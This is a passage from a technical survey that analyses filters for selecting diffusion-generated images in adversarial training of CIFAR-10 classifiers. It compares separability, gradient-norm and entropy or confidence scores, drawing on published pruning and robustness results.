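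Compactness could still serve the same purpose as spacing. In the Gaussian model, the performance of a classifier trained on synthetic data alone depends on the ratio of the class mean to the noise, so halving the noise helps as much as doubling $c$. A filter can't cleanly achieve this, though, because it measures distance from a centroid that the labeller helped to define. In the worked example, the centroid of the samples with positive pseudo-labels is 1.17 along $u$ and 0.34 across it. If the filter kept only the samples closest to that point and to its mirror image, the average would point in the same direction as it does for the unfiltered data, 10.3° from $\mu$. Compared with the threshold on $u^\top x$, such a filter would cause neither systematic harm nor improvement in the strict limit. With photographs, it would also narrow coverage by removing unusual but correct images, such as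 a bird from an odd angle.

Another possibility is that the printed rule has the order reversed and the filter kept the largest sums. That would fit the stated aim better, since a typical image (13.4) would then rank above an ambiguous one (10), and the image twice as far out would rank highest. However, an image can have a large sum without resembling any class. Suppose an embedding is equally far from all ten centroids and lies one unit outside the nine-dimensional space they span. Its score is $10\sqrt2\approx14.1$, higher than a typical image's, so a broken or meaningless image could pass for a well-separated one.

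Which rule produced the results can't be determined from public code. Neither version of the paper links to an implementation of the filter, and the publication list on the website of Ouyang, the first author, links only to the preprint. The 2022 version by Ouyang and colleagues does link to a repository, but it contains a third party's unofficial implementation of the adversarial training method of Gowal and colleagues, used because no official PyTorch version was public. The two versions of the paper describe the filter in identical words, so comparing them doesn't identify the rule either. Outsiders therefore can't be certain which rule achieved the reported robust accuracy of 56.08% with a million images, and anyone repeating the test would have to run at least the all-centroid and own-centroid rules side by side.

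## Selecting by gradient norm

Ouyang and colleagues designed their separability filter to keep the most distinguishable images, whereas their gradient-norm filter keeps images that a trained classifier misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. The rationale is that these images would change a classifier most. Keeping them works within limits in ordinary training on real photographs, but most of the evidence favours removing them in adversarial training. Generated images add another difficulty, because a wrong pseudo-label is very likely to produce a large gradient.

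### The score and its origin in data pruning

The gradient of the loss on one image records how fast that loss changes with each weight of the network. Ouyang and colleagues compute it with a pre-trained WRN-28-10 and score the image by the gradient's length:

$$s(x)=\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\mathrm{ce}}\big(f(x;\theta),\,g(x)\big)\big\|_2 ,$$

where $g(x)$ is the pseudo-label. Within each class the filter keeps the $K$ images with the largest scores. The reason they give is that an image with a larger gradient is more informative for training another model.

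The same score was already in use for data pruning, which removes part of a real training set to save computation. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, named it GraNd (for "gradient normed") and justified it by looking at a single training step. If $v_j$ is the gradient on example $j$ and $\eta$ the learning rate, the step changes the weights by $-\eta\sum_j v_j$. The loss on any other example, with gradient $v_*$, then falls by about $\eta\sum_j v_*^\top v_j$. Leaving example $j$ out of the step changes this fall by

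$$\eta\,\big|v_*^\top v_j\big|\;\le\;\eta\,\|v_*\|\,\|v_j\| .$$

An example with a small gradient therefore has little effect on what the network learns about other examples. The converse doesn't hold, as Paul and colleagues point out, because large gradients can cancel each other. The bound also ignores the sign of $v_*^\top v_j$. A training step on a picture of a dog labeled "cat" changes the model a great deal, but it will probably raise the loss on other pictures of dogs.

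Paul and colleagues could remove half of CIFAR-10 without losing clean accuracy, and a quarter of CIFAR-100 while losing about one point at most. They scored images with an approximation to GraNd, explained below, that takes less compute, and averaged the scores over ten training runs. Scores from a single network worked less well, which matters here because Ouyang and colleagues mention only one scoring network.

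The images with the very highest scores were also poor choices. When Paul and colleagues kept 40% of CIFAR-10, the best selection left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images. When they randomized the labels of a random 10% of the images, the best selection left out more of the top-scoring images. Accuracy dropped sharply with very heavy pruning, probably because the hardest images alone cover the distribution badly.

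GraNd does not work on untrained networks with random weights, although the first version of the paper reported that it did. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, found that at this stage the score mostly tracks the length of the input vector and selects no better than chance. He traced the earlier result to a software bug, and Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper. Kirsch did reproduce the results for the score that takes less compute after 20 epochs (passes over the training set), and he found GraNd useful later in training. The correction therefore doesn't undermine a filter that scores images with a trained network.

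### What makes a gradient large

For the last layer of a classifier the gradient has a simple closed form. That layer turns the embedding $h$ into one number per class, $z=Wh+b$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Write $y$ for the label as a vector with a one in the labelled class and zeros elsewhere. The cross-entropy loss is then

$$\ell_{\mathrm{ce}}=-y^\top z+\log\sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{\mathrm{ce}}}{\partial z}=p-y .$$

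Each $z_k$ depends on its own row of $W$ through the product with $h$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_W\,\ell_{\mathrm{ce}}=(p-y)\,h^\top,\qquad \big\|\nabla_W\,\ell_{\mathrm{ce}}\big\|=\|p-y\|\cdot\|h\| .$$

The norm is the length of the prediction error times the length of the embedding. (Including the biases $b$ replaces $\|h\|$ with $\sqrt{\|h\|^2+1}$.)

The error vector also determines the gradient for the rest of the network, which is the sum over classes of $(p_k-y_k)\nabla_\theta z_k$. If the vectors $\nabla_\theta z_k$ are roughly at right angles and similar in length, both across classes and across images, the full gradient norm is roughly proportional to $\|p-y\|$. Paul and colleagues call the average of $\|p-y\|$ over training runs the EL2N score, which is the score mentioned above that takes less compute. They found that it approximates GraNd well after a few epochs and is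 slightly better for pruning.

Three images, all with label 1, show how the error length behaves.

| Predicted probabilities | Relation to the label | $\lVert p-y\rVert$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | Confident agreement | 0.02 |
| (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | Hesitant agreement | 0.65 |
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | Confident contradiction | 1.39 |

The filter keeps images with large gradient norms, so it ranks the image with the contradicted label first. Embedding length could change this order only if the hesitant image's embedding were more than twice as long as that of the image with the contradicted label.

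With ten classes, the error length is at most $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.95$ when the label is the scoring network's most probable class, and it reaches that value only if all ten probabilities are equal. The error length always exceeds 0.95 when the network assigns more than about 67% to a class other than the label. If embeddings have similar lengths, every image whose label differs from such a confident prediction therefore ranks above every image whose label matches the network's top prediction.

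### One network labels and another scores

Such contradictions couldn't occur if the same network assigned the pseudo-labels and computed the scores, because the pseudo-label would always be that network's top prediction. The filter would then select ambiguous images. In the experiments of Ouyang and colleagues, however, LaNet assigns the labels and a WRN-28-10 computes the scores, so the images on which the two networks disagree should rank highest. These images are also the most likely to have wrong labels.

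This is an inference from the formula. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how often the networks disagreed or how many of the selected images had wrong labels. As a hypothetical example, suppose the WRN-28-10 confidently contradicts LaNet on 5% of five million images, or 250,000, spread evenly over the classes. A filter that keeps one million images would take all 250,000. They would then make up a quarter of the training images, compared with 5% of a random sample, and their share would be larger still if the filter kept fewer images.

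The label may be correct even when the two networks disagree. If the scoring network was adversarially trained, and therefore less accurate on unaltered images, many disagreements would be its mistakes, and the filter would collect correctly labelled images that robust classifiers often misclassify. The network is described only as pre-trained. A simple precaution would be to discard images on which the two networks disagree before ranking the rest. Another would be to skip the top-ranked images, as Paul and colleagues did in their best selections.

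### The robust gradient norm

The second version of the filter replaces the ordinary loss with the robust one. For the min-max loss the score is

$$s_{\mathrm{rob}}(x)=\Big\|\nabla_\theta\max_{\delta\in S}\ell_{\mathrm{ce}}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),g(x)\big)\Big\|_2 .$$

By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the inner maximum is the ordinary gradient at the worst-case image, so the attack has to find that image before the gradient can be computed. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie used this fact in *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) to adapt data-selection methods to adversarial training. For the last layer, the score becomes $\|p'-y\|\cdot\|h'\|$, where $p'$ and $h'$ are the probabilities and the embedding of the attacked image.

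The attack raises some scores more than others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, analyse a linear classifier with two classes, where a hard image lies close to the boundary and an easy one far from it. They prove that the attack widens the gap between the two images' gradient norms, provided that the attack is smaller than the average of their distances from the boundary and that the hard image has the larger norm throughout. The gap widens because the predicted probability changes fastest near the boundary.

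A numerical example shows the effect and adds a mislabelled image, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The error is one minus the probability of the labelled class, and the attack moves every image one unit towards the wrong side.

| Image | Distance from boundary | Error before attack | Error after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3, correct side | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Hard | 0.5, correct side | 0.38 | 0.62 |
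| Mislabelled | 3, wrong side | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The gap between the hard and the easy image grows from 0.33 to 0.50, while the mislabelled image's lead over the hard one shrinks from 0.57 to 0.36. The mislabelled image's error was already close to the maximum, so the attack could hardly increase it. In a deep network the ranking can change more, because the network may classify an image with 98% confidence and still misclassify it under attack. The image's error length then jumps from 0.02 to nearly 1.4, about the same as a mislabelled image's. The robust score should therefore select a mixture of mislabelled and fragile images, with a smaller share of wrong labels than the standard score does. This may partly explain why, with 50,000 selected images, Ouyang and colleagues measured 55.23% robust accuracy for the robust score and 49.47% for the standard one.

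Ouyang and colleagues don't specify which "robust loss" they used for scoring. If it was the TRADES loss they train with, wrong labels would matter even less, because the KL term doesn't use the label. Its gradient depends on $\beta(p'-p)$, where $p'-p$ is the change that the attack causes in the prediction. The term therefore adds almost nothing to the gradient of a mislabelled image with a stable prediction, but it can add a lot to that of a fragile image. With a large enough $\beta$, fragile images would rank above mislabelled ones.

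The robust score is informative only if the scoring network is somewhat robust. An attack within the usual limit fools an ordinary network on most images, which pushes their error lengths towards the maximum of $\sqrt2$, leaving little difference to rank them by. For example, *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained without attacks had 11.55% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack within that limit.

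The robust score also takes about eleven times as much computation as the standard score, because a ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes to the one that the standard score needs. Scoring a pool of five million images this way takes about 55 million passes. Training for 40 million image draws with a ten-step attack takes about 440 million, so if both networks are the same size, the robust score would add roughly an eighth to the training computation and the standard score about 1%. These figures assume an efficient way of getting a separate gradient for each image, which the last-layer formula doesn't need, since an ordinary backward pass returns only the sum over a batch.

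### Hard images in adversarial training

The pruning results of Paul and colleagues are for clean accuracy. For robust accuracy, several studies on real photographs found it best to remove the hardest images.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, measured how stably a network learns each image, defined as the share of training epochs after which it classifies the attacked image correctly. They ranked the images by stability, averaged the rankings over several runs, and called the least stable images low-quality. Many of these were ambiguous to people, but wrong labels explained only a small part of the problem. Learning stability is closely related to gradient norm, because an image that a network keeps misclassifying under attack also keeps a large robust error $\|p'-y\|$. Dong and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they ranked images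 by predicted probability.

They then removed images either at random or starting from the lowest quality, retrained a ResNet-18 (a smaller network than the WRN-28-10) from scratch and tested it with AutoAttack. With plain PGD training, they could remove up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of Tiny-ImageNet, starting from the lowest quality, and lose less than 1% in robust accuracy. Removing a smaller number of the worst images from CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy above the level for the full set. Removing the same number of images at random gave much worse results. In a separate experiment, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, lost 8% of adversarial accuracy by dropping a random 40% of CIFAR-10.

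When Dong and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into a low-quality and a high-quality half, ordinary training reached higher clean accuracy on the low-quality half, while adversarial training was far more robust on the high-quality half. A pruning rule that works for ordinary training may therefore need to be reversed for adversarial training.

Lee and colleagues found the same for CIFAR-10. They ranked images by how often a network misclassified them during training and then trained adversarially on different parts of the set.

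| Real training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Only the 10,000 easiest | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| Only the 10,000 hardest | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The last row is the most relevant to a filter that keeps the hardest images. Its robust accuracy is below the 10% expected from guessing, although ordinary training on the same 10,000 images reached 77.60% clean accuracy. Removing the hardest images from the full set raised robust accuracy by 1.56 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.49 points. The gain stopped growing once the removed share passed about 20%, so the moderately hard images were still useful.

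Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to memorisation. Networks trained on the 5,000 hardest images classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while networks that hadn't seen them got almost none right. Training on these images apparently taught the networks the individual images but nothing that carried over to similar ones. Robust test accuracy also began to fall at the point in training when the network started to fit the hard images. When Lee and colleagues replaced the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones, robust accuracy hardly changed, so the original labels had evidently contributed little to robustness.

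The choice of attack matters a great deal when evaluating methods that emphasise hard images. Dong and colleagues retested GAIRAT, a training method that in their analysis puts extra weight on low-quality images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, GAIRAT scored 59.51%, about seven points above standard PGD training (52.07%). Under AutoAttack, it scored 32.34%, about sixteen points below standard PGD training (48.12%). Testing a gradient-norm filter with PGD alone could overstate the filter's benefit in the same way.

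*The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) turns the preference for easy images into a selection method called EasyCore. It keeps the images with the smallest average gradient norm over training, but takes the gradient with respect to the input pixels instead of the weights. The two norms differ, though both contain the error $p-y$ and tend to be small when the network predicts the label confidently. EasyCore improved adversarial accuracy over other selection methods by up to 5% under TRADES training and up to 7% under ordinary training. The comparison is lenient because these are the best cases and most of the competing methods aim at clean accuracy. Still, the results show that the reverse of the published filter's rule is a serious candidate.

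### Selection to save computation

Other studies select images mainly to make adversarial training faster. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, pruned the training data and reported speed-ups of up to 3.44 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.02 times on CIFAR-100, with robust accuracy similar to or better than that of full training. This is evidence that much of the data is redundant, but the main gain was in speed rather than robustness.

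Coreset methods choose a small subset to represent the whole training set. Many try to match the combined gradient of all the data, so a gradient's direction matters as well as its norm. In *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022), Dolatabadi and colleagues attack the images, choose a subset, train on it for several epochs and then choose again. They prove convergence under certain conditions and apply the method to several kinds of adversarial training, including TRADES. A one-off filter's scores reflect a fixed network and may soon be out of date for the classifier being trained. Repeating the selection avoids this problem but requires access to the whole pool throughout training.

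Ye and colleagues keep every image but attack only a quarter of each batch. One of their rules favours images whose gradient points in the same direction as the batch average, regardless of its length. On CIFAR-10 it gave 32.19% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, barely more than random choice (30.23%) and well below attacking every image (38.02%). A margin-based rule, which favours images near the decision boundary, gave 40.25%. This appears to contradict the finding that hard images hurt, but the evidence is weak. The scores come from PGD alone, which gave misleading results for GAIRAT, and the 38.02% baseline is far below the 51.04% that Dong and colleagues measured for a similar network under a 1,000-step attack. Training time fell by 22%, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, although Ye and colleagues describe the reduction as nearly a factor of two.

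A score that doesn't use labels can't favor an image because its label is wrong. In *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) choose a subset that keeps the embeddings of images close to those of their attacked versions. They developed the method for networks that learn without labels and found that it speeds up training considerably without much loss of robustness. Applying it to generated images would avoid the problem of two disagreeing networks, but they did not test it for this purpose.

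### What carries over to generated images

Comparing the removal of low-quality images with the removal of random ones is close to the equal-size test for a filter, and the set with fewer hard images gives the more robust classifier. If generated images behave like real ones, a filter should avoid selecting those with the largest robust gradient norms. Dong and colleagues similarly advise extra care in choosing high-quality data to enlarge a training set.

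Label errors are another reason to follow this advice. They are rare in CIFAR-10, where hard images are mostly ambiguous or unusual. Pseudo-labelled images contain more errors, and the generator can also produce broken pictures that belong to no class. Paul and colleagues' experiment with a tenth of the labels randomised is therefore a better guide to a generated pool than their results on the original labels.

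Other differences weaken the analogy between pruning and filtering. Pruning a real data set removes images without replacing them, which accounts for part of the loss in clean accuracy. A filter can replace each rejected image with another from the pool, and the real training images, including the hard ones, remain in the mixture. Favouring easy generated images might therefore reduce clean accuracy less than pruning does. It might also add little if the selected images resemble real ones that the classifier already handles well. Network size may also matter, since Dong and colleagues suspect that larger networks could make better use of hard images.

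The results on real data suggest ranking the generated images by robust gradient norm, removing those with the largest norms, and testing different cutoffs. Ouyang and colleagues tested only images with the largest norms, so their experiment can't show whether a middle or lower range would have done better.

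## Selecting by entropy or classifier confidence

The pruning results suggest keeping the hardest images out of adversarial training, and the labeller's predicted probabilities can be used to find them with little computation. Several standard recipes for adversarial training on generated images use this kind of selection, but there is little evidence that it helps. The recipes' main results don't isolate its effect, and a related filter that discards doubtful images added only 0.1 points of robust accuracy.

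### Two measures of certainty

Let $p_k$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$. Its top-class confidence $c$ and its entropy $H$ are

$$c=\max_k p_k,\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k ,$$

with natural logarithms and $0\log 0$ counted as zero. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With ten classes it is at most $\log 10\approx2.30$, when all ten are equally likely. A filter for certain images keeps those with the highest confidence or the lowest entropy in each class. Ranking within classes matters because classifiers are more certain about some classes than others, and a single ranking over the whole pool would leave too few images of the harder ones.

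With two classes, entropy and classifier confidence always give the same ranking. With three or more, the rankings can differ because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

| Predicted probabilities | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| (0.60, 0.40, 0.00) | 0.60 | 0.67 |

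Both scores rank the 90% image first. Confidence ranks the 70% image second, but entropy ranks it last. Compared with a confidence filter, an entropy filter is therefore more likely to keep an image of an animal that could be a cat or a dog, and more likely to discard one that faintly resembles several classes. That might be an advantage if malformed images tend to make the classifier spread its probability across several classes.

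The scores converge for very certain images. If the confidence is at least one half, the entropy with ten classes satisfies

$$h(c)\;\le\;H(p)\;\le\;h(c)+(1-c)\log 9,\qquad h(c)=-c\log c-(1-c)\log(1-c).$$

The lower limit applies when one other class has all the remaining probability, and the upper limit when the nine other classes share it equally. At 99% confidence the entropy is between 0.056 and 0.078, while at 98% it is at least 0.098. An image above 99% confidence therefore ranks as more certain than any image below 98% on both scores. A filter that keeps only the most certain fifth of a good generator's output probably selects mostly within this range, where the choice of score makes little difference.

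Neither score uses the pseudo-label. This is harmless if the scoring network also assigned the label, since the label is then its top class. But if another network or the generator supplied the label, a mislabelled image can still have low entropy and high confidence. An image with probabilities (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and label 1 has an entropy of 0.11, lower than any in the table. A safer score is the probability of the assigned label, which is 0.01 for this image.

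### The case for certain images, and the case against

The main reason to keep the images that the labeller is most confident about is that fewer of them should have wrong labels. If the labeller is calibrated, so that predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time, the expected share of wrong labels in any selection by confidence is one minus the average confidence. A pool of five million images with an average confidence of 96% would contain about 200,000 wrong labels, and a selected million with an average of 99.9% would contain about 1,000. The true number would probably be higher, because neural networks are often overconfident and a labeller calibrated on photographs may not be calibrated on generated images. Selecting by confidence should still reject most of the wrongly labelled images.

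Filtering is likely to raise robust accuracy only slightly. When Gowal and colleagues raised labeller accuracy by 21 points, robust accuracy rose by 2.6 points, or about 0.12 for each point. If the relation is roughly linear, removing every error made by a labeller that is wrong on 4% of images would add about half a point. Removing the errors of LaNet, which is wrong on 1% of CIFAR-10 test images, would add about 0.1 points. This is a crude extrapolation, because error rates on generated images may be higher and a filter discards mislabelled images without correcting them.

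Classifier confidence is a less reliable way to identify malformed images. A classifier has to divide its probability among the ten classes even if the image shows none of them. It will often be uncertain about such an image, but nothing in ordinary training prevents it from being confident.

The argument against keeping only confident images is that the filter also removes useful ones. In a linear model with two classes, confidence grows with distance from the decision boundary, so a confidence threshold is the same as the threshold on $|u^\top x|$ in the earlier worked example, which pulled the classifier towards the labeller. Images far from the boundary contribute little to the KL term of TRADES, because an attack hardly changes the prediction on them. A strict cutoff also breaks the coverage condition by excluding real but ambiguous kinds of image.

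The scoring network affects how easy the selected images are. The usual labeller is an ordinary classifier, so the images it classifies most confidently may include many that are hard for a robust classifier. An adversarially trained scoring network would probably select easier images.

The fraction of images discarded also matters. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, removing the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10 improved robust accuracy a little, while keeping only the easiest fifth lowered it a lot. Much of that loss came from having fewer images, a problem that a large generated pool avoids. Even so, these results support discarding the least certain images much more than keeping only the most certain ones.

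### Nearly the reverse of the gradient-norm filter

When one network assigns the labels and computes the scores, keeping certain images is almost the opposite of keeping images with large gradients. The gradient norm depends mainly on the error length $\|p-y\|$, and with the top class as the label this is

$$\|p-y\|^2=(1-c)^2+\sum_{k\neq \text{top}}p_k^2 .$$

The last sum is largest when one rival class has all the remaining probability and smallest when the nine other classes share it equally. With ten classes, this gives

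$$1.05\,(1-c)\;\le\;\|p-y\|\;\le\;1.42\,(1-c).$$

The error length is therefore nearly proportional to one minus the classifier's confidence. The images in the table above have error lengths of 0.12, 0.37 and 0.57, so a gradient-norm filter would rank them in the opposite order to a confidence filter. If embeddings have similar lengths and each filter keeps one million images from a pool of five million, they should select almost none of the same images.

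An entropy filter and a gradient-norm filter can keep the same image when the labels come from a source other than the network that computes the entropy. The confidently mislabelled image described above has very low entropy but a large gradient, so both filters would keep it. Ouyang and colleagues also tested an entropy filter with labels from LaNet, so this overlap could occur there if a different network computed the entropy. A filter that ranks images by the probability of the assigned label would discard the image, while the gradient-norm filter would still keep it.

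### Discarding images on which two networks disagree

A second network can catch some of the errors that one network's confidence misses. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) trained robust classifiers on DDPM images and compared three networks for labelling them. BiT, SplitNet and LaNet score 98.5%, 98.7% and 99.0% on the CIFAR-10 test set, and the choice between them slightly changed the results of adversarial training. The networks gave different labels to up to 10% of the generated images. They can disagree on at most 3.8% of the test images, which is the sum of their error rates there. By this measure, a larger share of the DDPM images was ambiguous.

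Sehwag and colleagues found that some of the disputed images were not photorealistic or had wrong labels, and that even a person would have trouble classifying them. Checking millions of images by hand would be impractical, so they automated the check with LaNet and SplitNet. They left out BiT because it learns from ImageNet, a large external dataset, and they wanted to avoid extra real data.

Their rule discards an image only if the two networks predict different classes and both have less than 90% confidence. With $p^L$ for LaNet's probabilities and $p^S$ for SplitNet's, the condition for discarding is

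$$\arg\max_k p^L_k\neq\arg\max_k p^S_k\quad\text{and}\quad \max_k p^L_k<0.9\quad\text{and}\quad\max_k p^S_k<0.9 .$$

Sehwag and colleagues also tried thresholds of 50% and 75%. The following hypothetical images show how the rule works.

| LaNet's prediction | SplitNet's prediction | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, 55% | Cat, 50% | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Cat, 70% | Dog, 60% | Keep | Discard | Discard |
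| Cat, 85% | Dog, 60% | Keep | Keep | Discard |
| Cat, 97% | Dog, 95% | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Unlike an ordinary confidence filter, this rule keeps every image on which the two networks agree, even if both are uncertain. It can therefore remove only images on which they disagree, which make up at most about a tenth of the pool. Its weakness, shown in the last row, is that it keeps an image when both networks are confident but predict different labels, even though at least one of them is wrong.

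A higher threshold discards more images, and the highest one tested, 90%, gave the best results. An even stricter rule that discards every disputed image might have done better, but the paper doesn't report testing it.

The filter improved robust accuracy by 0.1 points. Sehwag and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs, and repeated runs elsewhere differ by at least that much, so chance could explain the whole gain. However, based on the labeller experiments, removing the errors of a 99% accurate labeller should produce a gain of about this size. The filter may well work as intended but help little because so few labels were wrong.

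Changing the training targets can make a larger difference without discarding any images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested label smoothing, which takes a small part of the target probability from the labelled class and spreads it over the classes. Smoothing of 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35%. Reducing the effect of wrong labels may explain only part of this gain, because label smoothing also limits overconfidence.

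### Confidence selection in the standard recipes

The usual method of selecting by confidence comes from work on real images. In 2019 Carmon and colleagues took extra training images for CIFAR-10 from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images, most of which falls outside the ten classes. They trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten, which produced the 500,000 images that Rebuffi and colleagues later used as their real-data comparison. Carmon's filter was mainly needed to find relevant images, which is much less necessary with a generator trained on CIFAR-10 because the images it produces are already relevant.

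Rebuffi and colleagues nevertheless used it for generated images. They drew five million images from each generator, scored them with the ordinary WRN-28-10 that also supplied the pseudo-labels, and kept the 100,000 highest-scoring images in each class, for a total of one million, or a fifth of the pool.

They also measured how selection changed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of image features in a generated set with those of real images. A lower FID means a closer match. VDVAE, in the first row below, is a variational autoencoder and the weakest of the three generators.

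| Generator | FID of its ordinary output | FID of the selected million |
|---|---|---|
| VDVAE | 36.88 | 26.44 |
| BigGAN | 11.07 | 13.78 |
| DDPM | 3.28 | 6.84 |

Selection brought the weakest generator's images closer to the real distribution and moved the other two generators' images further away. A plausible explanation is that VDVAE produces many poor images, so removing them outweighs the loss of variety. Most DDPM images are good, so the filter mainly removes variety. A higher FID doesn't necessarily make the selected images worse for training, because FID predicts robustness imperfectly. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM (2.57 against 3.15), but its images improved robust accuracy less.

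The published accounts of the DDPM images conflict. Rebuffi and colleagues describe all their generated sets as selected. Gowal and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the earlier paper, describe selection only for BigGAN and VDVAE, and the FID of 3.15 for their DDPM set is consistent with unselected images. Both papers report the same results for networks trained on a million DDPM images, with 85.97% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy for the WRN-28-10, and 86.94% and 63.58% for the larger WRN-70-16. Separate runs on different images would be unlikely to match to a hundredth of a point in all four numbers, so the results probably come from the same networks. It is unclear whether those networks were trained on selected or unselected images. The two papers therefore probably don't provide a comparison of selected and unselected sets of equal size.

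BigGAN's results show how little a network can learn from easy images. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 only on BigGAN images selected by confidence, and its robust accuracy was about 52 points higher on unseen BigGAN images than on real test images. For a network trained on DDPM images, the gap was about six points. Gowal and colleagues suggest that BigGAN images are easier to classify robustly because they lack diversity. The confidence filter may have reduced diversity further, but the generators differ in so many ways that its contribution to the gap can't be determined.

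Wang and colleagues continued the practice with EDM, a newer diffusion model. For their standard set of one million CIFAR-10 images, they generated five million, scored each with an ordinary WRN-28-10 and kept the top 20% in every class. They labeled each image with the class they had requested from the generator. They don't specify whether the score was the probability of the requested class or the highest probability of any class. Selecting by the first would discard a requested cat that looks like a dog, while selecting by the second could keep it, labeled as a cat.

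They used every generated image, without selection, for larger sets and for two other photograph datasets. Their experiment on the amount of data therefore changes both size and selection. A WRN-28-10 trained on the selected million reached 63.35% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and one trained on five million unselected images reached 64.05%. The share of real images in each batch may also have changed, since their usual setting was 30% with one million generated images and 20% with more.

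This comes close to the whole-pool comparison, if the million images were selected from those five million. Training on both sets lasted 400 passes over the equivalent of CIFAR-10, so the network saw each selected image about 14 times and each image in the larger set only about three times. The larger set still gave a result 0.70 points better. Five runs with the selected million had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The four million less certain images evidently did no serious harm, and adding them probably helped.

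The result doesn't show whether a selected million images would be better than a random million, because the main results of Wang and colleagues include no random million for comparison. But for someone who already has the whole pool, those results are a reason to use all of it.

### Diffusion images are already easy to classify

A low-entropy filter is most useful when the pool contains many images the classifier is unsure about. Yamaguchi and Fukuda (2023), in *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets*, found that classifiers tend to be confident about diffusion images. They studied why classifiers trained only on generated images do worse than those trained on real ones, using EDM on CIFAR-10 with ordinary, non-adversarial training.

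The method produces images between real and generated by adding noise to a real image for a chosen number of steps and then using the diffusion model to remove it. The number of steps controls how much of the information in the result comes from the model. After a few steps, the result retains most of the original image, while after all 100 it is fully generated.

They trained a ResNet-18 on each version of the data and tested it on real images. Clean accuracy fell steadily as the model's contribution grew, from 89.52% with real images to 87.41% at 50 steps and 84.15% with fully generated ones. They then passed the images through a classifier trained on real CIFAR-10. The average entropy of its predictions fell as the number of steps rose, so generated images were easier to classify than real ones. In a two-dimensional plot of the classifier's features, the generated images clustered near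 the centre of the real distribution and covered its outer edge poorly.

Yamaguchi and Fukuda attribute this concentration to the denoising process. Each denoising step makes an image more likely under the model, which moves it towards the most typical images. Added noise is supposed to prevent the images from collapsing there, but apparently does so only partly. In theory, this process reproduces the whole distribution if the model is exact and the steps are small enough, so the concentration probably comes from errors in the learned model or in the sampling. A better diffusion model might reduce it.

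Poor image quality is unlikely to be the main cause. A classifier trained to detect EDM images from their pixels was right only 56.15% of the time, little better than guessing, compared with 89.56% for StyleGAN3 images. Detection can be much easier with other generators and training procedures. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise DDPM images, and it was right 98.3% of the time.

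The generator underrepresents unusual images, and selecting low-entropy images strengthens this bias by removing many of the unusual ones it does produce. The real training images in the mixture supply some of the missing variety, but there are only 50,000 of them.

The ranking also becomes less meaningful when most images are easy. Confidences of 99.99% and 99.999% both mean that a wrong label is very unlikely. With two classes, they correspond to logit differences of 9.2 and 11.5. These differences scale with the length of the embedding, so an image can rank higher because its features are stronger, even if its label is no more reliable. A filter that keeps the top fifth may have to choose mainly among such images.

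A pool of generated images can have low average entropy and still contain a small share of bad images. Sehwag and colleagues' labellers disagreed on up to a tenth of DDPM images, and removing the doubtful ones among these would reduce variety only slightly. Yamaguchi and Fukuda's pool may have a smaller share of such images, because they used EDM, a newer generator, in a version that generates images for a requested class. Either way, there is a better case for removing the images the classifier is least certain about than for keeping only those it is most certain about.

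The loss of accuracy in ordinary training doesn't carry over directly to adversarial training. When Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on a million DDPM images alone, it reached 53.1% robust accuracy on real test images, compared with 48.7% after training on the 50,000 real ones. Using twenty times as many images apparently made up for their being too typical. The result doesn't show whether a million less typical images would have done even better.

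### Keeping or generating uncertain images

If generated data lack unusual images, a filter could instead keep the images with high entropy. These lie near the boundary between classes and might help a classifier locate it more precisely. Yamaguchi and Fukuda have a similar aim in recommending that diffusion models be improved to cover the outer edge of the distribution.

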